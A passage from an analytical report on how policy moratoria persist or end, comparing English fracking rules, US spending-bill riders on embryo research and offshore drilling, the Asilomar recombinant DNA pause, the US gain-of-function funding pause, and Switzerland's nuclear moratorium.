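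Four months later, Cuadrilla's work on a second well at the site caused a magnitude 2.9 earthquake. The ground moved about 250 times (10^2.4) as much as in a tremor at the limit, and residents reported minor damage to their homes. The quake greatly weakened the argument for a looser limit. It also exposed a weakness in the rule, because the fault slipped more than two days after Cuadrilla had stopped pumping.

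### A moratorium that ministers could lift alone

The British government halted fracking in England on November 2, 2019, six weeks before a general election. TRT World's *UK halts fracking due to earthquake fears* reports that the Oil and Gas Authority, then the industry's regulator, had found no way to clearly predict the likelihood or severity of earthquakes caused by fracking. Under a 2015 law, companies needed a minister's consent for each fracking operation. Business Secretary Andrea Leadsom announced that the government would presume against giving consent until it had "compelling new evidence".

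Nobody defined "compelling" or set a date for reviewing the evidence. Parliament had not voted on the moratorium, so a later minister could end it by announcing a different policy.

In April 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up gas prices, ministers asked the British Geological Survey whether the science had changed. The survey reported that earthquakes from fracking were still very difficult to forecast. Companies had fractured only three shale gas wells in Britain, and better predictions would need data from more wells. The moratorium prevented companies from collecting the data needed to reassess it.

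Liz Truss's new government published the survey's review on September 22 and lifted the moratorium the same day. Her business secretary, Jacob Rees-Mogg, argued that the country should accept more risk to secure its energy supply, and that drilling would provide the missing data. The second argument was logical, because the moratorium prevented the drilling needed to gather the evidence for lifting it. But the Conservatives had won the 2019 election on a promise not to support fracking unless science showed categorically that it was safe, and the review had not shown that.

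Many Conservative MPs objected, including some from areas with shale. On October 19 the government defeated a Labour attempt to make time for a bill banning fracking, after a chaotic evening in which ministers disagreed about whether the vote was a vote of confidence. Truss resigned the next day. On October 27 her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium 35 days after she had lifted it, and no company had fractured a well in between.

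### The bill of November 2026

Oil Price's *Britain set to outlaw fracking after decades of debate* notes that many people assumed Britain had already banned fracking. Labour promised a permanent ban in its 2024 election manifesto. Horton (2025) reported in *Fracking Labour to speed up permanent ban plans* that Energy Secretary Ed Miliband was hurrying to legislate because the rival party Reform UK had promised to bring fracking back. Once the ban was law, a future government would have to win a vote in Parliament to lift it, including the votes of MPs whose constituencies sit on shale.

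The government introduced the Energy Independence Bill on November 4, 2026. Full Fact's *Is the government on track to pass an Energy Independence Act?* (2026) found that the bill had not become law by November 24. The law firm Travers Smith's *The Energy Independence Bill* (2026) describes fracking as "effectively banned" under the bill, which removes the regulator's power to grant new petroleum licenses. news.at's *London will neue Öl- und Gasfelder in der Nordsee verbieten* confirms that the ban on new licenses covers onshore licenses in England.

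The government's account is narrower. In a parliamentary answer from June, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Fracking* (2026), the minister Lord Whitehead said that the bill would prevent new licenses and that England had an "effective moratorium" on fracking for shale gas. The November 2025 plan left existing licenses under that moratorium, according to DrillOrDrop's *Government ban on new onshore oil and gas licences* (2025). If the final law keeps this division, a later minister could still allow fracking on already licensed land without asking Parliament.

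The justification has also changed. In a reply to a petition, the UK Government (2026) attributed the moratorium to earthquakes but gave its clean energy plans as the reason for ending new licenses. A company that could forecast earthquakes perfectly would meet the 2019 condition and still be unable to get a new license.

The moratorium also covers only large operations, because the law defines fracking as using more than 1,000 cubic meters of fluid at any one stage, or more than 10,000 in all. In a December 2025 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2025), an MP said a company planned to use more fluid at Burniston, in North Yorkshire, than Cuadrilla had pumped on any day in the week before the 2019 earthquake. The operator of another Yorkshire site, West Newton, planned a smaller frack for autumn 2026, according to Hayhurst (2026). The government told the petitioners it was keeping the rules for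 such work under review. Hayhurst also reports that Cuadrilla must return Preston New Road to farmland by the end of 2026.

Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own fracking policies. Scottish ministers announced what they called an effective ban in 2017, but when the chemicals company Ineos sued, the government's lawyer told the court that the phrase was only a gloss. The judge accepted in 2018 that no legal ban existed. Northern Ireland's government agreed to a temporary halt on petroleum licensing in December 2024. On November 30, 2026, its Assembly passed a bill to end licensing altogether, but the bill still needed royal assent, according to The Journal's *‘Important milestone’ as Northern Ireland moves closer to fracking ban*.

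### Why only England changed course

New York never let high-volume fracking start, while England reversed itself repeatedly, partly because of who made the decisions. After 2015, NYSDEC could not have changed course without new findings that would survive a lawsuit. An English minister could change policy with a statement to Parliament. Rees-Mogg lifted the moratorium this way, and Sunak's government restored it within five weeks.

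Politics mattered at least as much as legal protection. New York had Democratic governors throughout, and from 2015 on, none of them wanted to reopen the question. In Britain, three prime ministers from the same party changed the policy. Boris Johnson's government imposed the moratorium in 2019, Liz Truss lifted it in 2022, and Rishi Sunak restored it later that year. Stronger legal protection might have slowed Truss, but it would not have won over her own MPs, whose opposition ended her policy.

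A statute will probably protect the English ban less than it protects New York's. A British government with a secure majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal a law, and the House of Lords can only delay the repeal. In New York, supporters of fracking would need to win the governorship and both houses of the legislature. Chris Sawyer, an oil and gas lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects legislation to make the bill's measures harder for future governments to reverse, but the Conservatives and Reform UK have already promised to overturn the ban on new North Sea licenses, according to City AM's *King's Speech*.

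The kind of harm also affected what could count as evidence. Scientists can detect an earthquake within seconds and trace it to a particular well. Illness may take years to appear and has many causes, so New York's health question was harder to answer. But New York's ban did not cut off the evidence its health department wanted, because researchers could study health effects next door in Pennsylvania, where companies drilled thousands of wells. Data from those wells are much less useful for understanding the faults under Lancashire, so England's ban largely cut off the evidence needed about earthquakes there.

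### What New York gave up and avoided

Landowners in the Southern Tier lost the chance to earn signing payments and a share of the gas revenue. In 2016, the economists Andrew Boslett, Todd Guilfoos and Corey Lang used the state border as a natural experiment and estimated that the moratorium had lowered house prices by about 23% in the New York counties where drilling was most likely. That is a large loss for a poor region, and it reflects how buyers weighed the likely income from drilling against the likely nuisance.

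But buyers could not foresee the fall in gas prices. The main American benchmark averaged almost $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 and less than $3 in 2015, so many wells might never have recovered their costs. New York's highest court had also ruled in June 2014 that towns could ban drilling on their own. Martens estimated that local bans and protected areas would have put 63% of the state's Marcellus Shale off limits anyway. The Village Sun reports that state officials also say the region has attracted investment in clean energy instead. They have not shown that this investment replaced what drilling would have brought.

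The health evidence from Pennsylvania became stronger after New York made its decision. A 2017 study by Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Katherine Meckel examined more than a million births there. Babies whose mothers lived within a kilometer of a fracked well were about 25% more likely to have a low birth weight, and the effect disappeared beyond three kilometers. In 2023, University of Pittsburgh researchers working for the state found that people with asthma were four to five times as likely to have a severe attack if they lived near producing wells. The researchers also found a higher risk of lymphoma, a rare cancer, among children living within a mile of a well, but no link with childhood leukemia.

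These studies compare people who live near wells with people who do not, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the results. The birth study is the most persuasive because it also compared siblings born before and after drilling began. It supports the health department's caution, although the department could not have known the result in 2014.

If the harm fades within three kilometers, New York could have protected residents without a total ban by keeping wells that far from homes. But a circle with that radius covers about 11 square miles, and the Southern Tier has few gaps of that size between houses, so the rule would have left landowners with little of the income they wanted. Drilling would also have benefited some people and harmed others, since a farmer who leases land collects the payments while a neighbor without gas rights breathes the same air. Nobody appears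 to have compared the benefits and harms for New York on a common scale. New Yorkers still burn gas from Pennsylvania, so their state avoided the local harm of drilling without giving up the fuel.

### Doubts about British shale

Britain may have given up much less, because nobody knows how much of its shale gas is recoverable. In 2013 the British Geological Survey (BGS) estimated that the main shale formation in northern England held about 1,300 trillion cubic feet of gas. In 2019 researchers at the University of Nottingham and the BGS tested rock samples with a new method and put the figure at about 140 trillion. If companies could recover a tenth of the gas, it would supply Britain at its 2019 rate of use for more than 45 years under the higher estimate and about five under the lower one. The lower figure came from very few samples, and the industry disputed it. More wells would help settle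 this question too.

Even a large find might not have made gas much cheaper, because Britain trades gas with the rest of Europe and sellers can charge the European price. Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary who commissioned the 2022 review, made this point that spring, months before he joined the government that lifted the moratorium. Chris Cornelius, the geologist who founded Cuadrilla, said in September 2022 that Britain's shale was too broken up by faults for fracking to succeed on any large scale.

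## Bans renewed each year in United States spending bills

An appropriations rider is a policy restriction that Congress attaches to a yearly spending bill. It normally lapses when the fiscal year ends on September 30, unless Congress renews it. Some riders have lasted for decades, although they should be among the easiest bans to end because opponents only have to refuse to renew them. Since 1996, Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos. Since December 2015, it has also prevented the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, from considering trials with genetically modified embryos. A rider against offshore drilling lasted from the early 1980s until 2008, when Congress let it lapse.

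### How a rider gets renewed

Many riders begin "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used" and then name the activity Congress wants to stop. The Congressional Research Service (2016) calls such a clause a limitation because it restricts the use of money without changing existing law. House rules generally forbid changes to existing law in a spending bill but allow limitations. Members have to invoke these rules, however, and Streeter (2007) notes that a rider has the force of law if nobody objects to it in time.

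Congress divides its yearly spending among twelve bills. The chair of a subcommittee drafts each one, usually starting from last year's text. An old rider therefore usually stays in the bill unless a member proposes an amendment to remove it and wins a vote. Negotiators from the House and Senate then settle the differences between their versions, and party leaders often combine several bills into a package that members must accept or reject as a whole. If they reject it and pass nothing else, many federal agencies have to close.

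Congress seldom finishes its spending bills on time, so it passes a continuing resolution, a law that temporarily funds federal agencies. In a 2020 report that it has since updated, the Congressional Research Service found that Congress had needed at least one in all but three of the 47 fiscal years from 1977 to 2023. A continuing resolution usually provides money on the previous year's terms. The one for the start of fiscal 2026 funded agencies "under the authority and conditions provided in such Acts", meaning the previous year's spending laws, and those conditions include riders.

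Congress funded all of fiscal 2025 through a continuing resolution that covered all twelve regular spending bills, according to a Congressional Research Service table. Instead of replacing temporary funding with new bills, it renewed the old riders for another year by reference, without restating them.

Legislators can make exceptions, called anomalies, to last year's terms. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), by the law firm Akin, describes them as a way to keep programs from breaking while Congress finishes its work. Removing an old provision can take just one sentence, but getting everyone to agree to it is difficult. In *119th Congress Public Law 37*, the spending law of November 2025, legislators ended a provision from fiscal 2024 by naming it and declaring that it "shall no longer apply".

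### Three bodies that must agree

The political scientist George Tsebelis explained in *Veto Players* (2002) why a law becomes harder to change when more people or bodies can veto changes to it. Each accepts only proposals it likes at least as much as the current law.

Suppose the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to change the law on embryo trials, where 0 means no trials and 10 means trials on the same terms as any other medicine. The House wants 2, the Senate 6 and the president 9, and each prefers laws closer to its own position. If the law is at 4, the House accepts only proposals from 0 to 4, and the Senate only those from 4 to 8. The law therefore stays at 4, although the Senate and the president both want a looser one. Any law from 2 to 9 would be stuck in the same way. If a newly elected House wanted 7, all three could agree to loosen the law from 4 to anywhere up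 to 8.

This example assumes that current law continues if the three cannot agree. A rider is supposed to lapse, so any one of the three should be able to end it by refusing to renew it, but in practice doing so would mean rejecting the whole spending bill.

Suppose the House would lose 5 points if the rider disappeared, the Senate would gain 2, and each would lose 50 if the government shut down. The Senate will not shut down the government to gain 2 points, and the House knows this. When time runs out, they pass a continuing resolution on last year's terms, and the rider survives. The Senate could offer the House a concession in return for dropping the rider, but the House would want at least 5 points and the Senate would give up at most 2. A rider can last for decades this way even if most legislators mildly dislike it.

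One determined person can be enough to keep a rider in a spending bill. A subcommittee chair can leave it in the draft, and a negotiator can refuse to sign an agreement without it. One senator can use up days before a deadline by refusing to let colleagues skip procedural steps.

The same obstacles that protect an old rider make a new one hard to add. Representative Chellie Pingree, a senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, lost a committee vote in 2025 on a rider that would have protected pesticide makers from lawsuits. She later got negotiators to remove it, according to The New Lede's *A “hard fight”*. A fact sheet from Rep. Bobby Scott's office, *Democrats Eliminate Every Single Extreme Republican Policy Rider from Appropriations Package*, claims that Democrats kept more than 140 proposed provisions out of one group of fiscal 2026 bills. The count is partisan, but it shows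 how much an outnumbered party can block. The agriculture bill for the same year, which funds the FDA, kept its old rider on embryos.

### The rider on modified embryos

In the spring of 2015, scientists in China reported the first attempt to edit the genes of human embryos, using embryos that could not develop into babies. That June, House Republicans added a provision to the FDA's spending bill for fiscal 2016 that would bar the agency from considering such work. Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican who chaired the agriculture subcommittee, proposed the ban. *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015) reported that the bill would also have made the FDA set up a committee including religious experts to review a forthcoming study of embryos with three genetic parents. The ban became law in December.

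The rider is worded to prevent trials from starting by default. A company that wants to test a new treatment on people files an application with the FDA and may start 30 days after the agency receives it, unless the agency objects. If Congress had only cut off the money for reviewing these applications, trials could have started automatically. Section 734 of the November 2025 law, which contains the rider's text for fiscal 2026, therefore forbids the FDA to acknowledge an application for research in which scientists would deliberately make or alter a human embryo so that it carries "a heritable genetic modification". The law treats any such application as one the agency never received, so the 30 days never begin.

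The rider restricts only the FDA's spending, but it stops privately funded trials too, because nobody may legally run one without the agency's permission. Applicants have no refusal they can challenge in court, just as landowners had none while they waited for New York's fracking review.

Ending the rider would not legalize genetically edited babies. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* explains that a trial would still need an application in effect at the FDA. The rider prevents the agency from reading a proposal and deciding on it. Without the rider, the agency could reject a dangerous proposal or demand more animal studies, as it does with other treatments.

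The rider nearly disappeared in May 2019, when Democrats controlled the House. Sanford Bishop, the new chair of the agriculture subcommittee, removed it from the fiscal 2020 bill. About two weeks later, in a voice vote, the full committee adopted Aderholt's amendment to restore it, as Wagner reported in *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*.

Bishop had been torn about removing the rider, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). After talking to colleagues, he came to see it as a safeguard until the committees responsible for health law acted. Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, objected that it kept the FDA from judging applications on their merits, but she accepted the amendment too. Six months earlier, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of twins whose genes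 he had edited as embryos, which made it a bad time for lawmakers to appear permissive. Congress does not appear to have passed the permanent law Bishop was waiting for.

The rider was in both the House and Senate drafts by 2023, according to the Southern Baptist Convention's public policy arm, which supports the rider (ERLC, 2023). In June 2026 the House voted 213 to 210 to pass its agriculture bill for fiscal 2027 (LegiScan, *US HB8646*, 2026). The bill again contains the rider, as section 734. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026), FDA lawyers who reviewed the bill in *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, suggested that the section might be "a step into more prohibitive constraints in the future", although Congress had been renewing the same restriction for a decade.

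The Senate had not passed the bill by late November, so a continuing resolution was funding the FDA until December 11, largely on the previous year's terms. The House had approved that resolution by 370 votes to 48 and the Senate by 90 to 6, according to Mondaq's *Washington’s New Deadline*. Legislators were voting to keep the government open, so these votes are little evidence of their views on embryos. They did use the resolution to pause a change they cared about, an administration plan for awarding research grants, as Kovac (2026) reported in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*.

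Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) points out that they will still need 60 of 100 Senate votes and a Republican president's agreement. Even if the new committee chairs drop the rider from their drafts, its supporters will have several chances to restore it.

### Mitochondrial replacement in the United States and Britain

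The rider also blocks mitochondrial replacement, a treatment that does not edit genes. Mitochondria supply most of a cell's energy and have a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause blindness, heart failure and early death. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA, which holds nearly all their genes, into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, either before or after fertilization. The child then gets almost all of its mitochondrial DNA from the donor.

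The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, whether trials would be ethical. In February 2016 the institute said they could be, under strict conditions. It wanted doctors to begin with male embryos, because men do not pass on their mitochondria. But the new rider was already in force, and the FDA said it could not allow the research. *Overcoming bioethical, legal, and hereditary barriers to mitochondrial replacement therapy* criticizes the institute for calling the procedure a "heritable genetic modification", the term Congress had used in the rider, even though the institute considered it very different from editing nuclear genes.

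Some scientists argue that the procedure does not modify genes and compare it to an organ transplant. *Mitochondrial replacement approaches* adds that using only male embryos would avoid the question of inheritance. A narrower reading of the rider might therefore have allowed the trials that the institute recommended. Nobody could test that reading by applying to run a trial, because the FDA could not acknowledge the application.

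Britain started with a stronger ban, a permanent statute that prohibited clinics from implanting embryos with altered DNA, but Parliament had given ministers the power to propose an exception for mitochondrial disease. Researchers in Newcastle had held a license to study the procedure since 2005, and expert panels had reviewed its safety several times. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the exception by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords agreed. The fertility regulator must approve each patient. Australia legalized the treatment in 2022.

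Britain's permanent ban was easier to change than the American ban, which expires every year, because the British vote was about mitochondrial replacement alone. Members of Parliament could approve it without endorsing gene editing, which remained illegal, or putting any government agency's budget at risk. American legislators have never had a comparable vote.

By July 2025, when the Newcastle team reported its first results, the regulator had approved all 32 applications it had decided on. Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* that doctors had fertilized the eggs of 22 women. Eight of the women (36%) became pregnant. Seven had given birth to eight babies, including twins, and one was still pregnant.

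Some of the mother's mitochondria are always carried over with the transferred DNA. McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025) could not detect her mutation in the blood of five of the eight newborns. In the other three, 5%, 12% and 16% of the mitochondrial DNA carried it, which doctors consider too little to cause disease. *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* reports that all eight children were healthy at birth and developing normally. One later needed treatment for an irregular heartbeat and high blood fats, and another had a form of infant epilepsy that went away without treatment. The team could not tell whether the procedure contributed to either problem.

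Eight children are too few to establish that the treatment is safe, and doctors cannot easily sample organs such as the brain or heart. The share of faulty mitochondria can also grow. Hyslop and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which the mother's mitochondrial DNA took over completely in about a fifth of stem cell lines grown from such embryos. In an earlier group of six babies, born after a related procedure for infertility, one had 40% to 60% of the mother's mitochondrial DNA type. These results justify long follow-up and limits on who may have the treatment, and an approved trial could require both.

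Many women at risk have another option. If only some of a woman's mitochondria are faulty, doctors can test her embryos and implant one with few faulty mitochondria. In Newcastle, 39 women had this treatment, and 16 became pregnant. American clinics can offer it too. It cannot help women whose mitochondria all carry the mutation, and they would gain most from a change in American law. If the United States approved patients at Britain's rate, adjusted for population, perhaps twenty women a year would qualify. The ban is a serious loss for those families, but there are too few of them to make a party delay a spending bill.

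### Dickey-Wicker and the ways around it

The older embryo rider is named after Republican representatives Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker. Congress first passed it in January 1996, in a continuing resolution, and has renewed it each year since. It bars federal health agencies from funding research that destroys human embryos or exposes them to serious risk, or the creation of embryos for research. As a result, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American medical research, cannot pay for most experiments on embryos.

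Scientists may still do this research with other money. In 2004 California voters approved $3 billion in state funding for stem cell research, partly to replace missing federal funds. Private companies and foundations have also paid for embryo research. *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation*, from the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, presented the FDA rider as closing this gap, since Dickey-Wicker did not affect privately funded trials.

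Government lawyers found another way around Dickey-Wicker. Scientists obtain embryonic stem cells by destroying an embryo, but the cells can then multiply in a laboratory for years. In 1999 the health department's chief lawyer concluded that the cells were not embryos, so the NIH could fund work on them if someone else had paid to obtain them. President George W. Bush accepted this distinction in 2001 but limited funding to cells that already existed. President Obama removed that limit in 2009.

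Two researchers who worked with adult stem cells sued, and in August 2010 a federal judge ordered the NIH to stop funding the work. An appeals court reversed the order the next year. The judges found the rider ambiguous and noted that Congress had kept renewing it while knowing how the government interpreted it, so the yearly renewals helped protect the loophole as well as the ban. The FDA rider has no similar loophole, because a company that finds other funding still needs permission for a trial, which only the FDA can give.

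### The offshore drilling ban that lapsed

In 1981 Congress barred the Interior Department from spending money to lease waters off parts of California for oil and gas drilling. Legislators renewed the ban every year and widened it until it covered most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts and part of the Gulf of Mexico. Coastal residents and tourism businesses supported it, and few voters objected while fuel was cheap.

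By July 2008 gasoline cost more than $4 a gallon. President George W. Bush lifted a separate presidential ban on offshore drilling that month and pressed Congress to end its own. Republicans campaigned on the issue, and polls showed more Americans wanted the drilling. In September the Democrats who controlled Congress needed a continuing resolution to fund the government past the November election. David Obey, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, announced they would leave the drilling ban out of it. Defending the ban could have meant a fight with the president over a government shutdown just before the election.

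Opponents of this rider had an angry public and a president on their side. Ending it also required no explicit vote for drilling, so coastal Democrats could let it lapse without endorsing drilling. By contrast, few people outside affected families and research groups know about the embryo riders, which don't draw voters' attention by raising prices.

The end of the ban did not quickly lead to drilling. A separate law kept most of the eastern Gulf closed, and the Interior Department still had to plan and hold lease sales elsewhere. The department was preparing a sale off Virginia when BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf in April 2010, and it canceled the sale the next month.

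### The case for a yearly vote

Defenders of riders can point to the Constitution, which lets Congress decide whether and on what terms to fund government programs (Stiff, 2021, *Regular Appropriations Acts*). Elected representatives who think an agency should stay out of a field are entitled to withhold the money. They also have to renew the restriction each year, which gives opponents a regular chance to end it that they would not have with a permanent statute. The drilling rider ended when it came up for renewal, and in 2019 a committee openly discussed whether the embryo rider should continue.

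Heritable gene editing also has opponents well beyond the anti-abortion movement. In Biopolitical Times' *What Rider?*, the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that supports abortion rights, welcomed the rider's return. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* cites a survey of 39 countries, of which 25 banned human gene editing by law and four by guidelines. If a scientist makes a harmful change to an embryo, the child cannot consent to it and may pass it on to their own children. The organizers of an international summit in 2015 opposed any clinical use until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in its favor.

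*Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* notes that the U.S. National Academies suggested in 2017 that heritable editing might one day be acceptable for some serious diseases, and did not call for a moratorium. The spending-bill rider is stricter than that position because it sets no condition for lifting the ban. Public opinion depends on the purpose of the editing. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, but only 19% approved of doing so to raise intelligence. Most also said that testing on human embryos to develop the techniques would go too far.

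Opposition to gene editing is a weak argument for blocking mitochondrial replacement, which carries different risks and had conditional support from the government's own advisers. A yearly review should give Congress a chance to separate the two, as Britain's Parliament did. But members have to vote on a spending package as a whole, and those who would allow the treatment must persuade colleagues to change text that most are content to copy. Swiss legislators at least debate each extension of their moratorium on genetically modified crops. Congress could hold a separate recorded vote on the embryo rider every few years, or exempt mitochondrial replacement and leave the ban on editing in place.

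## Moratoria that ended

In July 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments, and seven months later they agreed to resume most of them. The United States government paused funding for some virus research from October 2014 to December 2017. Switzerland's ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants expired on schedule in 2000. In each case, other rules were ready to replace the halt and influential people wanted the work to go on, though nobody had proved the technology safe. Stricter bans on the virus research and the nuclear plants followed years later.

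### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. They mostly used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some of them worried that altered bacteria could escape and spread new genes. The biochemist Paul Berg led a National Academy of Sciences committee on the question. Its eleven members published a letter in the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974).

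In 1974, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", a letter from a US National Academy of Sciences committee, asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second linked DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that bacteria could copy. Scientists were to wait until they had evaluated the hazards better or had found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The committee admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

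This exit condition was almost as vague as "until more is known", the loosest wording in the island republic. But the committee also called for an international meeting early in 1975, which set a date for reconsidering the pause, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to develop the guidelines that would follow it. Scientists everywhere observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, although many protested.

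The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California. On the last day the participants debated a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records that an overwhelming majority agreed that most experiments could proceed under suitable containment. The participants still did not know how dangerous the experiments were, and they relied on the second half of the 1974 condition, a way to prevent spread. Some used their free time at the meeting to plan safer strains of bacteria.

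In June 1976 the NIH turned this approach into guidelines for the scientists it funded. It banned a few types of experiment and assigned the rest to four levels of containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

Graded rules let scientists gather evidence that they could not have gathered under a complete halt. Experts who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and several times after that, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no federal approval.

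The guidelines that replaced the scientists' months-long pause are still in force after fifty years. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biological hazards in the laboratory, while "removing red tape for low-risk research" (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The new policy would also cover naturally occurring germs that cause human disease (NIH comparison, 2026).

### Who decided at Asilomar

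Many of the people who called the pause stood to gain from ending it. Two signers of the letter, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had made some of the first recombinant molecules. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and its scientists used the technique to make human insulin, which American regulators approved in 1982. The organizers' *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) said that the method "promises to revolutionize the practice of molecular biology".

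Critics objected that scientists had decided a public question among themselves. Attendance was by invitation, and of the 155 participants, 134 came from research, government and industrial institutions and 21 from the news media. The organizers did not seek official delegates from government agencies, and they did not want tapes of the sessions copied or distributed. They also kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of people largely off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

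The criticism is fair, since laboratory neighbors would have shared the risk of an escape. Berg's group could answer that deciding how to contain bacteria takes expertise, and that the NIH held public hearings before it issued the guidelines. But being able to estimate how likely an accident is doesn't give experts any special right to decide how much risk other people should accept.

The scientists' pause on recombinant DNA research could still have ended if the public had been involved in the decision. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a board of local residents, who questioned scientists on both sides for months. The board recommended allowing the work with a few safeguards beyond the federal ones, and the council agreed in February 1977. The residents took about as long as the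 scientists had and reached much the same conclusion.

### The virus research pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research here means work that makes a virus or other germ more harmful or more contagious. Scientists hope it will help them learn which natural strains could cause a pandemic and prepare vaccines, but an accident with an altered virus could also start a pandemic. Influenza researchers had already tried a voluntary pause, which they announced in January 2012 for 60 days but kept for a year.

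In 2014 government laboratories mishandled anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington. That October the White House science office and the Department of Health and Human Services stopped new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The U.S. government (2014) called this both a pause and a "deliberative process". The Congressional Research Service noted at the time that the halt would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy.

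The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, drafted the recommendations, and the National Academies organized public discussions. The government expected to finish in 2015, according to BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014). The board reported in May 2016, the White House issued guidance in January 2017, and HHS adopted its policy that December. The NIH lifted the pause the same day, 38 months after it began. By then, the NIH had exempted about half of the roughly twenty projects it first stopped.

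Under the new policy, an HHS committee reviewed proposals that could create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen. Its members weighed the benefits against the risks and considered whether safer experiments could answer the same question. Other virus research went ahead under the usual rules. The committee worked largely in secret and reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years, so outsiders could not tell whether it was being careful or just had few projects to review.

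The government could end this pause because it controlled the conditions for ending it, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it halted licensing from 2012 to 2014. But a president could also halt the research again without asking Congress. The COVID-19 pandemic made the safety of virus laboratories a partisan dispute. The government wrote a broader review policy that was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave his science office 120 days to replace that policy.

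### The funding ban of July 2026

The replacement policy came on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It defines this research by seven outcomes, such as making a germ more transmissible or reviving an extinct one, and requires that the research also be capable of seriously harming society. Projects that might meet the definition can receive funding only after an independent body reviews them and confirms that they do not.

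The temporary suspension of the prohibited research has thus become a ban with no end date. The science office must review the policy at least every four years, and a later president could replace it. It is unclear how much research the ban covers. The policy states that such research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote adds that its value for vaccines and treatments should be weighed against the possible harm. Reviewers who follow the footnote will prohibit fewer projects.

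For the borderline projects, the ban works more like the graded rules of 1976, except that the government must first set up a body to review them. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that the agency has flagged stay paused until it has issued its own guidance and the review body is working. The government had 90 days, until October 18, to set up the body. The policy gives the deadline for guidance as November 17 in one part and mid-January 2027 in another. It is unclear whether the agencies met the October and November deadlines.

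The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that the ban's broad definitions would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. That would reduce accidents but not eliminate them, and supporters of the ban think that even a small chance of starting a pandemic is too great a risk. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and the government says it would need a new law to stop that research completely.

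### Switzerland's nuclear moratorium expires

In September 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster, 54.5% of Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on permits for new nuclear plants. On the same day, voters narrowly rejected a complete phase-out of nuclear power. The moratorium went into the constitution with a fixed end date, and it lapsed in 2000.

Opponents of nuclear power collected signatures for a proposal to continue the Swiss moratorium for another ten years, but 58.4% of voters rejected it in May 2003, after the first moratorium had ended. The proposal was a constitutional amendment, which in Switzerland needs a majority of both voters and cantons. Renewing the moratorium on genetically modified crops took only a majority in parliament, which its supporters had, while there was no comparable majority for keeping the nuclear moratorium.

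The end of the moratorium eventually led three Swiss power companies to apply, in 2008, to build new nuclear plants. The end of New Zealand's crop moratorium, by contrast, seems to have led to no commercial planting. The Swiss government was still considering the applications in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. It suspended them within days and soon decided to phase out nuclear power. In 2017, 58.2% of voters approved an energy law that forbids permits for new plants. Unlike the moratorium, this ban has no end date.

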